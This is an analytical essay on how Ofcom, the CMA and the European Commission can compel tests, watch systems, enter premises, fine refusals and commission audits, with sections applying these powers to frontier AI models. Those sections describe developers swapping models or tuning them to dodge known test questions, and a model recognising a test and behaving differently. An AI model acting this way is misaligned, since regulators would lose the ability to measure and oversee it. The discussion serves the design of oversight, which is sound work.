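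Companies objected that building a dataset is difficult. Google said it would need more than seven days, according to Ofcom's response to the consultation, *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* (2025). Another respondent pointed out that a company may be unable to identify the relevant characteristics of its users. Ofcom replied that seven days is only the statutory minimum for notices involving remote viewing, and that it would allow longer where necessary. Other test notices have no minimum period. Ofcom also agreed to discuss dataset criteria in advance in most cases.

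If a company has a test environment, a separate copy of the system where engineers can try things safely, Ofcom expects to use it in all but exceptional cases. If no suitable environment exists, Ofcom may order a test on the servers that run the live service, after weighing effects on users such as slower responses. Google had wanted Ofcom to rule out tests on live users altogether, while another respondent had urged it to keep the option.

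This default protects users, but a test environment can differ from the live service in ways that affect the result. It may lack the human moderators who review what the software flags, or run a newer version of the software that the company has not released. A careful regulator would therefore use the notice to ask the company for a list of the differences.

In most cases, Ofcom expects to receive results in aggregate form, such as totals, averages and percentages, so it rarely needs users' personal data. Ofcom revised its guidance in December 2025. Ofcom's *Statement* (2024), which carries a notice of that update, describes changes only to data preservation and coroners' requests, not to tests.

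### What a score of 94% means

Suppose Ofcom suspects that a social network's image classifier, a program that flags illegal images, misses too many of them. Ofcom supplies 1,000 images that it knows to be illegal and orders the company to run the classifier on them, and the classifier flags 940.

The estimated detection rate is 94%. A different 1,000 images would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures vary by chance. Here the standard error is the square root of 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.75 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 92.5% to 95.5%. With 4,000 images, the interval would be half as wide.

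That calculation treats the 1,000 images as a random sample of the illegal images people upload to the service. They probably aren't. Ofcom can most easily collect images that the authorities have known about for years, and the classifier's developers may well have trained it on the same ones. Suppose that 800 of the test images are old and 200 are new, whereas on the live service the proportions are reversed:

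| | Old images caught | New images caught | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's test set | 784 of 800 (98%) | 156 of 200 (78%) | 94% |
| 1,000 illegal images on the live service | 196 of 200 (98%) | 624 of 800 (78%) | 82% |

The same classifier catches 94% of illegal images in the test and 82% on the live service. The 12-point gap is eight times the margin of error. Adding more images in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 94%, and Ofcom would be more confident of a figure that doesn't describe the live service.

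A dataset from the company's own service has a different flaw. The company can label an image as illegal only if it has already been found, so undetected images are missing. If the dataset came entirely from the classifier's past catches, the classifier would score close to 100% on it. Adding reports from users and the police would help, because they include images the classifier missed.

The test also doesn't measure false alarms, since a program that flagged every picture would catch all 1,000. Suppose people upload 10 million pictures a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. At the live service's detection rate of 82%, it would catch 820 illegal pictures and flag almost 100,000 lawful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Ofcom would need to include lawful images in the test to measure the false alarm rate.

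Both problems affect what Ofcom should ask for in the notice. A total of "940 out of 1,000" does not show how results differ between old and new images. Ofcom can ask for separate totals for each group, and for the rate of false alarms, without receiving any personal data. But it has to either decide on the groups beforehand or ask for the result on each image and keep its own record of which group each image belongs to.

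### Whether the regulators have used these powers

There is no public sign that either regulator has ordered a test yet, but regulators don't usually publish their notices, so either could have done so.

Ofcom has had reason to consider ordering such a test. In May 2026, it stepped up its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube, which had failed to explain how they would make their recommender feeds safe for children (Ofcom, 2026). *Protecting children online*, an article by the law firm Slaughter and May, reported that Ofcom had already sent binding requests to both platforms and to Meta, and was "exploring using new inspection powers".

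Two months later, a dispute arose that a test could help to settle. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) expressed "serious doubts" about the age inference methods that some popular social media sites use. These methods estimate users' ages from their behavior, such as the videos they watch and the accounts they interact with (Young, *Ofcom investigates TikTok over 'serious doubts' its age checks work*, 2026). The law requires "highly effective" checks to keep children away from harmful material. On 16 July, Ofcom opened a case on whether TikTok is meeting its duties to protect children (*Investigation into TikTok Information Technologies UK Limited*, 2026). TikTok told the press that it was confident it met its obligations and that its methods were in line with those of its major peers.

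Much of this disagreement is about how often a classifier is right, which Ofcom can measure with its test power. The dataset is again the difficulty, because Ofcom would need accounts whose owners' true ages it knew. TikTok could supply accounts whose owners have proved their age with an identity document, but few of those owners will be twelve-year-olds who claimed to be nineteen, the users the system most needs to find. Ofcom might do better to recruit families who agree to confirm their children's ages and let TikTok run the classifier on the children's accounts. But parents who volunteer may supervise their children more closely than other parents do, and their children may use TikTok differently.

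### Who designs the tests

Designing the test requires statisticians and engineers who know how the product works, though a lawyer can draft the order. The CMA's Data, Technology and Analytics unit employs data scientists and engineers and would be the natural team to design a field trial. Ofcom employs technologists and data scientists in its online safety work. Its project teams decide what information they need, and a central team, the Information Registry, prepares and issues the notices and tracks the replies.

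The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission demand access to a company's algorithms and explanations of tests the company has already run, but it has no provision as explicit as section 69(5) for ordering the company to run a new test. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 as part of the Commission's in-house research service, gives technical support to investigations under the Act.

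These teams can be smaller than a platform's engineering staff, because the platform carries out most of the work. But they need to know enough to judge whether a company's objection, such as a claim that a test is infeasible, is valid or an excuse. The company can make its case early, in response to the draft notice.

### Ordering tests of frontier models

A duty to generate evidence would be useful in a law on frontier models. If a developer has never tested whether its model helps novices with dangerous biology, a demand for documents will produce no evidence on the question. An order modelled on section 69(5) could require the developer to run that test on the "helpful-only" version of the model, which outsiders cannot obtain without the developer's cooperation. It could also require the developer to ask the model the same questions before and after changing its safeguards.

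Supplying a dataset that the regulator keeps secret would also work for frontier models. Developers train their models on vast amounts of internet text, so a model may have seen a published test along with its answers, but it can't have seen questions that a regulator wrote and never released. Ofcom's practice of sending the dataset in advance would need to change, though. The regulator could, for instance, send encrypted files and release the password only when the test starts. The questions also pass through the developer's computers during the test, so the regulator should assume that they are no longer secret afterwards. If it has written 3,000 questions and uses 500 new ones each time, it can run six tests before it needs more.

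If a regulator lets a company run the test alone, it risks receiving substituted answers like those Goyal and colleagues simulated. Keeping the questions secret does not prove that the company put them to the right model.

Discussing parameters in advance suits frontier models less well. If a company learns that Ofcom will test how well it detects a certain kind of image, it can tune its classifier, but users benefit if the classifier really improves. A developer that learns which topic a regulator will test could train its model to refuse questions phrased in the expected way, or add a filter for them, without removing the underlying ability. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation worried that companies would learn from draft notices that they were under scrutiny and have time to hide information. Ofcom answered that it can skip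 the draft if it fears that a company will destroy documents. An AI regulator would want similar freedom where it fears that a developer will prepare for the test. It could discuss computing needs, security and the format of the results with the developer but keep the topic and questions secret.

Short, fixed tests are an even worse fit for frontier models. They work for an image classifier because the classifier does the same thing with every picture. Testing a frontier model involves elicitation, in which testers try to draw out an ability and base each attempt on the result of the last. If the model refuses a question, a tester may rephrase it, break it into smaller parts or give the model a search tool. Nobody can list those steps in a notice beforehand. The work also takes time, and even the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels allows at least 20 business days.

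The regulator would also need the model's replies, not just aggregate results, because a model can score zero because it refused to answer, as gpt-oss did, rather than because it lacked the information. If the regulator wrote the questions, the replies contain no users' personal data, but they may contain dangerous biological information.

A notice for a frontier model could instead fix the amount of effort. It might specify the version of the model, the tools available to it, the amount of computing power and 20 days of work, and let the regulator's staff choose each new set of questions after seeing the previous replies. Section 69 may allow this, because a test counts as "specified" if it falls within a category that the notice describes. But the guidance calls for a clear method and clear measures of success, which are easier to supply for a fixed test. The company's employees would also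 have to follow instructions that changed from day to day, and they would have little reason to search hard for their own model's dangerous abilities.

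## Watching tests, entering premises and penalising refusal

A regulator that orders a company to run a test has to trust the result unless its staff can watch. Ofcom can watch remotely. The CMA can supervise the test, but only after the company has failed to comply with a demand. Ofcom, the CMA and the European Commission can also enter a company's premises. In nearly all these situations, the company's employees keep control of the system.

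### Ofcom's remote viewing

Under section 100(3) of the Online Safety Act, part of its *Power to require information*, Ofcom can require a company to let an authorised person watch its systems working in real time, such as a recommender choosing videos for a user. It can also require the company to show the results of a test as they appear. Ofcom must give the company at least seven days' notice.

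Ofcom expects to use remote viewing less often than ordinary information notices, and typically only in serious or complex cases. It thinks a screen share on a video call will generally be enough. Bristows' *Ofcom finalises guidance on its OSA information gathering powers* lists this point among the additions Ofcom made after consulting companies. Ofcom may record the session if necessary and proportionate, and will probably also ask for the results in writing.

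The company's employees perform the test. Ofcom cannot control or alter the service, even when the test runs on the live version. Officials expect to talk to the employees throughout, so they could ask someone to scroll further or open another menu. But the notice sets the terms of the test beforehand, and it is unclear whether the company would have to agree to a request beyond those terms.

Suppose Ofcom wants to know whether a video app recommends self-harm videos to thirteen-year-olds. A company employee opens a test account with that age, watches ten sad videos and shares the screen while the app recommends the next fifty. The officials see each video and the order in which they appear, which a table of totals wouldn't show. But they can't tell from the screen whether the company has switched the test account to a gentler recommender than the one real children get. The safeguard against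 this is the law, which makes it a crime for a company to knowingly give Ofcom false information in response to a notice. Any officer who agreed to it may also be guilty of a crime.

### Entering premises

The powers of entry differ mainly in what the regulator must show beforehand and how much warning the company gets.

| Power | What the regulator needs | Notice | What its staff can do with the company's systems |
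|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom audit | A wish to assess compliance or the risk of a breach | 28 days | Watch the systems or a specified test running |
| Ofcom entry without a warrant | A need connected with its functions | 7 days | Inspect equipment and watch a specified test |
| Ofcom entry under a warrant | A suspected breach, plus an earlier refusal, urgency or a risk that notice would defeat the purpose | None | Operate equipment to extract stored information, or seize it |
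| CMA access (section 71) | An earlier failure to comply with an information notice or assist a skilled person | A date set by the CMA | Supervise the gathering of information and watch a test |
| CMA entry without a warrant (section 74) | A breach investigation and reasonable grounds to suspect that relevant information is there | 2 working days, or none at the investigated firm's premises | Demand and copy information |
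| CMA entry under a warrant (section 75) | The same grounds, plus evidence that other powers have failed or would fail | None | Operate equipment and demand passwords |
| Commission inspection (Article 69) | A task under its powers over very large platforms | No fixed minimum | Demand access to algorithms and explanations of them |

Ofcom's powers are in Schedule 12 to the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom doesn't need to suspect a breach to order an audit, and it can make the company pay some or all of the reasonable costs. Auditors can interview only willing staff. During an audit or an inspection, they can watch a test on a computer at the premises, much as they would by screen share. Ofcom says it will rarely enter premises, and only when it is unlikely to get the information using its other powers.

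Ofcom must apply to a justice of the peace (a lay magistrate in Northern Ireland) for a warrant. Officers with a warrant can use reasonable force, bring technical experts and take equipment away. Schedule 12 applies only to premises in the UK, so remote viewing is probably Ofcom's only way to watch the systems of a company without UK premises.

The CMA starts with less access. Section 71 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it supervise a firm's work or observe a test, in person or remotely, only once it considers that the firm has failed to comply with an information notice or to assist a skilled person (an outside expert whom the CMA has appointed or approved). If the CMA ordered a phone company to show a browser choice screen to 10,000 customers and the company showed it to only 4,000, the CMA could send staff to supervise a second attempt, but it could not have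 insisted on supervising the first.

Section 71 also applies only to designated firms and firms under investigation for a breach. The CMA can order other companies to run tests but has no power under this section to watch them do it.

CMA officers who enter premises without a warrant can copy information and stop people from interfering with it, but they have no express power to operate the firm's computers. A warrant from a court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal gives them that power and lets them require people to hand over passwords and encryption keys. It can also cover the home of an employee who keeps relevant information there, whereas Ofcom can't enter homes.

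The warrant powers come closest to letting a regulator's own staff operate a company's systems. CMA officers may operate equipment "for the purpose of producing information", whereas Ofcom's may do so only to get stored information into a form they can take away. The CMA could argue that typing a question into an AI model and saving the reply "produces" information, but that argument looks weak because a court issues the warrant to find information that is already on the premises or accessible from them.

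Article 69 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of a very large platform, or of another business that may know about a suspected infringement. Inspectors can copy records, question staff, seal rooms and bring outside experts. They can also require the company to give them access to its IT systems and algorithms and explain how they work. If the company resists an inspection that the Commission has formally ordered, the member state must help, with police if necessary. A national judge may check that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is needed.

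The Commission has used very similar powers in competition cases for decades. In 2008 it fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million after inspectors returned to its Munich premises and found a broken seal.

### The price of refusing

All three regulators can fine a company that obstructs them, but the maximum fines differ greatly.

| | Maximum fine for a company | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
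| CMA | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day | Fines of up to £30,000, plus £15,000 a day; obstructing officers during entry is a crime |
| Ofcom | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | Up to two years in prison for obstructing an inspection; named managers can face prosecution |
| Commission | 1% of annual worldwide turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day | No fines or crimes under the Commission's own powers |

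The CMA's limits come from section 88 of its Act, *Amount of penalties under section 87*. They are far below the 10% of worldwide turnover that the CMA can impose for breaking a conduct requirement, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table*. A firm could therefore sometimes save money by hiding the evidence.

If a firm with a turnover of £100 billion hands over internal tests proving that it broke a conduct requirement, it risks a fine of £10 billion. If it refuses, it risks £1 billion at once and then £13.7 million a day. At those maximum rates, it could refuse for 657 days before the penalties for refusing equalled the fine for the breach. The same calculation gives 365 days under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover for breaking the Act. The number of days doesn't depend on the firm's size, because every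 cap is a percentage of turnover.

The calculation depends on the regulator having no other way to prove the breach. The regulator might obtain the same documents with a warrant, and the firm would then face both fines. Still, a legislator could remove the incentive to refuse by setting the same cap for both fines, as the Online Safety Act does.

Personal liability also makes hiding evidence riskier. If a firm has named a senior manager in response to a CMA notice, and that manager fails without reasonable excuse to prevent the firm's non-compliance, the CMA can fine the manager as well as the firm. Section 87 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets the CMA fine individuals who obstruct its officers when they enter premises.

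Under the Online Safety Act, a manager named by the company commits a crime by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from ignoring an information notice. The punishment is a fine, but the manager can go to prison if the company gave false information, destroyed what Ofcom had asked for, or encrypted it to stop Ofcom from understanding it. Managers have a defence if they did not know the company had named them, so Ofcom normally asks for proof that they have seen the notice.

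Ofcom has to choose between these punishments. Once it has fined a company for failing to comply with a notice, nobody can prosecute the named manager for failing to prevent that offence. If the company has simply not replied, prosecuting the manager takes longer, because Ofcom must first issue a formal decision telling the company to comply and wait for the deadline in that decision to pass.

### Fines for ignored notices

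Ofcom has fined several companies for ignoring its notices, mostly small providers based abroad. Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026) reported three such cases in March:

- Kick Online Entertainment received a £30,000 fine, plus £200 a day for up to 60 days. Ofcom also fined it £800,000 for lacking age checks to keep children away from pornography.
- The provider of Im.ge, a file-sharing service, received a £20,000 fine for ignoring two requests.
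- 8579 LLC received a £50,000 fine, plus £250 a day for up to 60 days, and a separate £1.35 million fine over age checks.

In a similar case announced on 4 September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not answering a request and £700,000 for having no age checks.

Where Ofcom imposed both kinds of fine, the one for ignoring the notice was about 4% of the other. The statutory maximum is the same for both, so Ofcom's own decisions have made it cheap to ignore a notice. Kick's daily penalties would total no more than £12,000 even if it never replied.

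Ofcom has found it harder to collect fines than to impose them. Oliver Griffiths, who runs its online safety group, gave the totals to a House of Lords committee in a letter dated 6 October and headed *Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

Kick cannot have been one of the two that paid, because its fines alone came to £830,000. 8579 LLC and the provider in the September case can be ruled out for the same reason, though the September provider had had only a month to pay. The letter doesn't name the two, so Im.ge's £20,000 could be part of the sum. Ofcom's bulletin identifies one payer, Itai Tech, which also blocked users in the UK.

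If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, Ofcom first has to find assets or people to pursue, and it may need a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Griffiths reported that some providers had deliberately set up in places where company registers reveal little.

Some companies also dispute Ofcom's authority. 4chan, an American message board, sued Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025, arguing that Ofcom had no power over it. Two months later, Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring information requests.

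For serious breaches, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which cut off a service's income from the UK or block access to it. But it can't get them merely because a company hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths suggested allowing them for unpaid fines, which would give Ofcom a way to put pressure on companies with no UK assets to seize.

These results are a poor guide to how a large AI developer would behave. Ofcom expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and such firms usually have assets in the UK. A company with thousands of British business customers also has more to lose from a court order than an anonymous file-sharing site does.

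### Using these powers on AI developers

Escalation would work well in a law on frontier models. A developer that answered a notice fully could avoid having officers enter its premises, and the regulator would need a stronger reason for each more intrusive step. Both UK Acts also let the regulator skip steps when it fears that a company would destroy evidence if warned. An AI regulator would need the same exception, because a developer could delete the logs of an incident within minutes.

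Personal liability also carries over to frontier AI, and it could help with the problem of swapped models, since a regulator watching a screen can't tell which model is producing the replies. The regulator could require a named executive to state in writing which version ran and with which safeguards, and to give the hash of its weights file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. The executive could still lie, but the lie would be specific and easy to prove if investigators later examined the file.

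Fines on individuals might not deter such a lie. The CMA's maximum fine for an individual comes to £480,000 after 30 days. A senior executive at a frontier developer might be able to afford that, or the company might find a way to compensate them. It would be harder for the company to shield them from a prison sentence.

Remote viewing is a much worse fit. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to ask a model 500 biology questions, 20 times each. An official reading one reply a minute would need about 167 hours, or 24 seven-hour working days, to read all 10,000 replies. Watching could confirm that the test started with the right settings, but the regulator would still need the full logs to judge the results.

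Officials who can only watch also can't follow up on what they notice. If the model gives half of a dangerous answer, they have to persuade an employee to ask for the other half. The same limit applies to testing safeguards. An observer who could not change the settings could have found the flaw that METR reported in Anthropic's monitoring system only by guessing which setting to ask about.

A power like section 71, which applies only after a failure to comply, would often come too late. A developer could run a test as ordered, make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, and report a low score on time. The developer would have complied with the notice, so the regulator would have no right to supervise a better attempt. To prevent this, the law could let the regulator attend the first test of any model above a certain level of capability.

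Long notice periods are also a problem. Ofcom's seven-day notice period for remote viewing is reasonable for a planned test, but a regulator responding to an incident would need to start sooner. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent less than seven days at OpenAI's offices. The 28 days' notice before an audit would give a developer time to release a model or replace the version that the regulator wanted to examine.

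Location is the hardest problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, but their headquarters and most of their engineers are in the US. UK powers have different limits abroad:

- **Information notices.** Ofcom and the CMA can both demand information held abroad. Bristows' *DMCC Act investigating and monitoring digital markets* explains that the CMA can send a notice to a recipient outside the UK only if it meets certain criteria, such as doing business in the UK.
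- **Remote viewing.** Ofcom can require this of an online service with no UK premises.
- **Interviews.** Once it has opened an investigation, Ofcom can summon a provider's current and former staff from anywhere, and may question them by video. The CMA can compel only people in the UK.
- **Premises and equipment.** Neither regulator can enter a building or inspect a server abroad.

The CMA can get around part of the last limit. Its powers of access and entry cover information stored abroad, and section 71 also covers services provided from abroad. Officers in a London office could therefore require access to files on an American server through a computer there. EU law may allow something similar. In 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend a Commission demand for European staff's emails that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, stored in China. That was an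 interim ruling under the EU's law on foreign subsidies, but the same question would arise in an inspection under Article 69.

Such access would extend only to the systems that staff in the building have permission to use. A salesperson in London may be able to open internal documents but is unlikely to have access to a model without its safeguards. The CMA would get further at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. A developer that wanted to avoid inspections could close its most sensitive systems to British staff and present this as an ordinary security measure.

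A UK law could instead make remote access a condition of selling a model in the UK. The regulator's staff would test the model from London while its weights stayed on American servers. A developer that refused would lose its British customers, and the regulator wouldn't need a foreign court to enforce that.

But that threat protects people less from frontier models than from websites. When Itai Tech blocked British users, Ofcom closed its investigation because people in the UK could no longer easily reach the service. If a developer withdrew from the UK rather than accept testing, someone elsewhere could still use its model to help build a biological weapon, and its AI agents could still break into British computers. The UK would also lose much of its leverage over the company.

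## Reports by independent experts and auditors

Officials who watch a test may not know what to ask next, and few regulators can employ specialists in every system they supervise. Under some laws, an outside expert therefore spends weeks or months inside the company. In the UK, the regulator can commission a report on a question it chooses. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, each very large platform must hire its own auditor every year.

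### Skilled persons in financial regulation

The older model is section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It lets the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, accountancy firm or law firm. The regulator doesn't need to suspect a breach. It may use the report to diagnose a problem or to check that a bank has made the fixes it promised.

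The regulator can appoint the expert itself or tell the firm to do so. If the firm appoints the expert, the regulator must nominate or approve the choice. The firm usually proposes a shortlist and discloses any work the candidates have done for it. The FCA also keeps a panel of experts it has vetted in advance, sorted by subject. The firm's contract with the expert must let the expert speak directly to the regulator, so the firm can't use a confidentiality clause to control what the regulator hears.

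The firm and anyone who supplies it with relevant services must give the expert all the assistance the expert reasonably requires. If either refuses, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction.

The firm also pays for the report. The FCA commissions several dozen of these reports in a typical year, and each costs between tens of thousands of pounds and several million. Most of the cost is staff time: six consultants working for 12 weeks at £1,500 a day each would cost £540,000. That is similar to Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit of a frontier AI developer.

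The public rarely sees the results, because the Act makes it a crime for the regulator to disclose a firm's confidential information without consent, with some exceptions. In the best-known case, the FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory in January 2014 to examine how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory finished its report in September 2016, having found widespread mistreatment. The FCA published summaries but not the report itself, which leaked to the press. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018.

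A regulator can share lessons from these reports without naming anyone. In 2021 the Prudential Regulation Authority described common failings that skilled persons had found in banks' regulatory returns, the figures banks send to their supervisor. Other banks could then check their own returns for the same failings.

### The versions for online safety and digital markets

Parliament copied this model into section 104 of the Online Safety Act and section 79 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Ofcom can use section 104 to help identify a possible breach, or to understand how likely a company is to break the rules and how to reduce that risk. The CMA can use section 79 on designated firms and firms it is investigating for designation.

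Both regulators can appoint the expert or make the company appoint one they approve, and the company again pays. The duty to assist under section 104 extends to the company's current and former staff. This could matter a lot, because the engineer who built a recommender system may have left for a competitor.

Ofcom must obtain a skilled person's report before it can order a service to use approved technology to detect terrorist material or child sexual abuse. Parliament wanted an expert to examine the particular service first, because technology that works on public posts may be unsuitable for private messages.

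A skilled person's report leaves the method more open than a compelled test does. The expert can read the results one day and ask for different data the next. The company can still object that a request is unreasonable, but it has to justify the objection to the regulator. At the CMA, a refusal also triggers the section 71 power of supervision.

Most of these reports will probably stay private too. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026) argues that the legal limits on disclosing companies' confidential information encourage companies to be candid. That is plausible for trade secrets, but confidentiality also prevents parents, researchers and rival companies from checking whether the expert asked good questions.

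### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

By contrast, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers whether the platform has met the Act's due diligence duties and any commitments it made under codes of conduct. The platform chooses the auditor without needing the Commission's approval.

| | UK skilled person's report | EU platform audit |
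|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the regulator wants one | At least once a year |
| Question | Set by the regulator | Compliance with a long list of duties |
| Choice of expert | The regulator, or the company with the regulator's approval | The company |
| Who pays | The company | The company |
| Publication | Rare | Required, with confidential parts removed |

The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions and not influence the result. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor can't have done other work for the platform on the matters being audited, and it must promise not to do any for 12 months afterwards. It can't charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

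The Commission added detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. Before the audit, the platform describes to the auditor its internal controls, its algorithms, and any benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor then reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments", or "negative" on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements. The platform then has a month to say how it will carry them out, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it.

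Each conclusion has to offer "reasonable assurance", which means a high but not absolute level of confidence. The Regulation borrows its concepts from financial auditing, where auditors often multiply three probabilities:

*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Inherent risk is the chance that an error would occur if nobody checked. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

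For example, an auditor might check whether a platform meets its duty to give users a reason when it removes their posts. If the auditor puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and will accept a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the platform, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the platform fails to give reasons for 1% of removals, a random sample of 207 has a 12.5% chance of containing none of those failures, so the auditor needs to check at least 207 removals.

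If the auditor trusts the platform's controls more and puts control risk at 10%, detection risk can rise to 62.5% and a sample of 47 is enough. This greater trust in the company's own checks cuts the testing by more than three-quarters. The Regulation doesn't prescribe these figures, but the example shows why misjudging internal controls can weaken the rest of the audit.

### What the published audits found

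The platforms published the first round of audits in late November 2024. Large accountancy firms, including Deloitte, EY and KPMG, did most of the work. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion, but a platform that broke one minor rule gets the same overall opinion as one that broke ten important ones. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more informative.

Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since a private firm has little to gain from contradicting a regulator during an investigation. But these were often the most important duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks.

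The lack of agreed benchmarks is a more basic difficulty. An auditor can check whether a platform gave a user a reason for removing a post, but no similar check shows whether the platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to teenagers' mental health. The Act doesn't say how much harmful content is too much, so auditors have often had to work from the platform's own definitions, which means a platform can pass by setting itself an easy standard.

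The Commission left much of the method to auditors' professional judgement and expected their practice to develop with experience. The Act also provides for voluntary auditing standards. The auditors state in their reports that they are not giving a legal ruling on compliance. The Commission can still disagree with them and investigate a platform that has passed. This answers the worry that a friendly auditor could protect a platform from enforcement, but it also makes the audit opinion less valuable to everyone else.

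### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Critics of the Act also object that the platforms pay their auditors. Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000 the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and another $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon went out of business.

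The 12-month rule addresses part of the Andersen problem by barring an auditor from also advising the platform on the duties it is auditing. But the auditor can still sell the platform tax advice, and it will usually hope to win next year's audit.

Who can give the expert further work matters more than who pays. Companies also pay for skilled persons' reports, but a consultancy that writes a weak one for the FCA may lose its chance of approval for the next. An auditor that is harsh on a platform may lose it as a client. A legislator could keep annual audits but have the regulator assign the auditors and cover the cost through a levy on the companies.

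One clear advantage of annual audits is that they happen even when the regulator is busy, short of money or unaware of a problem. A skilled person, by contrast, examines only what the regulator has thought to ask about.

### Ofcom's questions about children's feeds

In 2026 Ofcom considered using skilled persons to examine some of the world's largest platforms. On 12 March it wrote to the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, demanding among other things that they make children's feeds safer. It gave them seven weeks to answer. On 21 May Ofcom set out the replies in *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). Meta promised to extend a content setting for teenagers from Instagram to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube offered no significant changes and maintained that their feeds were already safe.

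Ofcom disagreed, largely because of a survey in which 73% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had come across harmful content within a four-week period. When those children described one such occasion, 35% said they had been scrolling through their feed. Among secondary school children who had seen harmful content, 53% recalled seeing it on TikTok and 36% on YouTube.

These figures are good grounds for suspicion but aren't enough to settle the dispute. Children may misremember where they saw something, and they will mention a service they use for hours more often than one they rarely open. TikTok called it "very disappointing" that Ofcom had not acknowledged its safety features, as London South East reported, and YouTube said it worked with child safety experts.

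Ofcom also needed a way to check what Meta, TikTok and YouTube had said in reply to its binding requests. In May it said it was exploring an independent audit by a skilled expert, along with remote viewing of the companies' algorithms, moderation and age checks. Linklaters' *The UK’s Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) described this as a change of approach, since Ofcom had previously indicated it would keep such powers for the most serious cases. Linklaters represents Meta in a lawsuit against Ofcom.

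A skilled person could draw a random sample of the videos that TikTok showed to users it believed to be under 18, have trained reviewers label them, and compare the labels with those of TikTok's own classifier. They could then repeat this for accounts that TikTok had classed as adult but whose behaviour suggested that the user was a child. Neither the survey nor the companies' letters had included such a test. If the second group saw much more harmful material, the age checks would be the more likely cause. If both groups saw similar amounts, Ofcom would have more reason to examine the recommender.

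Ofcom promised an update in July on whether it would use these powers. On 16 July it instead opened its investigation into TikTok. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) says it will first use its formal powers to gather evidence, which will probably take at least three months. The document doesn't mention a skilled person.

There is no public sign that Ofcom has since commissioned a report on any of the three companies' feeds. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running list of developments, mentions no such report between mid-June and 29 October. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the TikTok investigation, and Ofcom could commission a report without announcing it.

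Ofcom announced in June that, in the meantime, it would check feeds another way, by setting up fictional accounts for children aged 13 to 17 and recording what social media and video services showed them. This method, called a sock-puppet audit, requires no cooperation from the companies. But a fictional child has no friends or years of viewing history, so its feed may differ from a real child's. Ofcom also cannot see from outside why the system chose a video.

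Meta's next dispute with Ofcom began on 6 October, when Ofcom started examining whether Meta had properly assessed the risks to children and the risks of illegal content (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)). It concerns a different product, Instagram Instants, a disappearing-content feature launched in May, according to *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* (Fox, 2026). Meta replied that Instants has safeguards, such as blocking screenshots, and that it had briefed Ofcom before the launch (Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*). Ofcom may not need an outside expert here, because it can start by reading the risk assessments. It has read more than a hundred from various companies, many of which changed their risk ratings after it commented.

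A regulator can't assume that a large company will answer information requests properly just because the law requires it. On 9 November Ofcom decided that Meta had five times broken its duty to provide information in the manner specified (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026)). Those requests came under the Communications Act, so the decision doesn't directly cover Meta's answers on children's feeds.

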